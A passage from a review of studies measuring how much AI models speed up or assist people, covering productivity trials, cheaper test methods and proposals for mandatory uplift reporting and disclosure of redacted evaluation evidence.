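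These results and the 1.8-fold advantage of Fable 5 in METR's pilot could both be right, although they seem to conflict. Opus 4.8 is newer than the pilot's Opus 4.6, so the gap between it and Fable 5 may have been smaller. METR's participants tried to make one program run faster, whereas merged work also depends on how quickly colleagues review it. Developers who lost Fable 5 may also have chosen easier tasks for two and a half weeks, or finished work that it had already helped them start. Hua's study is better evidence about developers' short-term output, and METR's pilot is better evidence about how quickly a person can do a given task.

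The larger effect of adopting an agent is less certain, because developers choose when to adopt one. They may do so at the start of a busy period, when their output would have risen anyway.

### Tests that need fewer people

Expert ratings are quick and can cover tasks too dangerous to carry out. They would be more useful if the experts compared work done with different models without knowing which model was used. That would reduce the influence of a new model's reputation, though the experts would still be judging plans rather than results.

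Autonomous tests need no participants. For work on a computer, they may be a better guide to a model's potential than a trial with novices, since the novices in the study by Zhang and colleagues often did worse than the models alone. For laboratory work, tests such as OpenAI's benchmark of routine data problems can show only whether a model's advice has improved.

The cheaper methods are most useful for deciding when a trial is worth running. A new model gives good reason to repeat a trial if it can now solve a step that stopped most of the participants, but not if it only scores higher on questions that models could already answer.

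### Reporting and repeating the studies

Aguirre and colleagues want policymakers to require AI developers to report how much uplift their models could provide. They also recommend standard uplift tests for hacking and a shared database that links misuse of AI to actual malicious activity. The database would help researchers check whether the uplift they measure in trials shows up in real attacks.

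The value of mandatory reporting would depend on what developers had to report. One person Paskov and colleagues interviewed said that developers' published reports often don't make clear whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice test or planned something difficult. If a law required developers to report only the trials they had already run, they could avoid bad news by running none. It would be better to require a current estimate and the evidence for it, and to have developers state plainly if nobody has tested people with the model.

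Commercial secrecy can leave readers with little evidence to check, even when an outside organisation does the assessment. Anthropic gave METR extensive access for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether any findings depended on it. A reporting law could require the same disclosures, so that readers would at least know which conclusions they have to take on trust.

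Some experiments with 2026 models have appeared, including METR's pilot on AI research and the randomised hacking trial by Yu and colleagues. For laboratory work, Rodriguez and colleagues think a new study could find greater uplift, because 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held novices back. The most informative next step would be to repeat the 2025 laboratory trial with the same tasks, giving one group a 2026 model and another the mid-2025 models, if those are still available.
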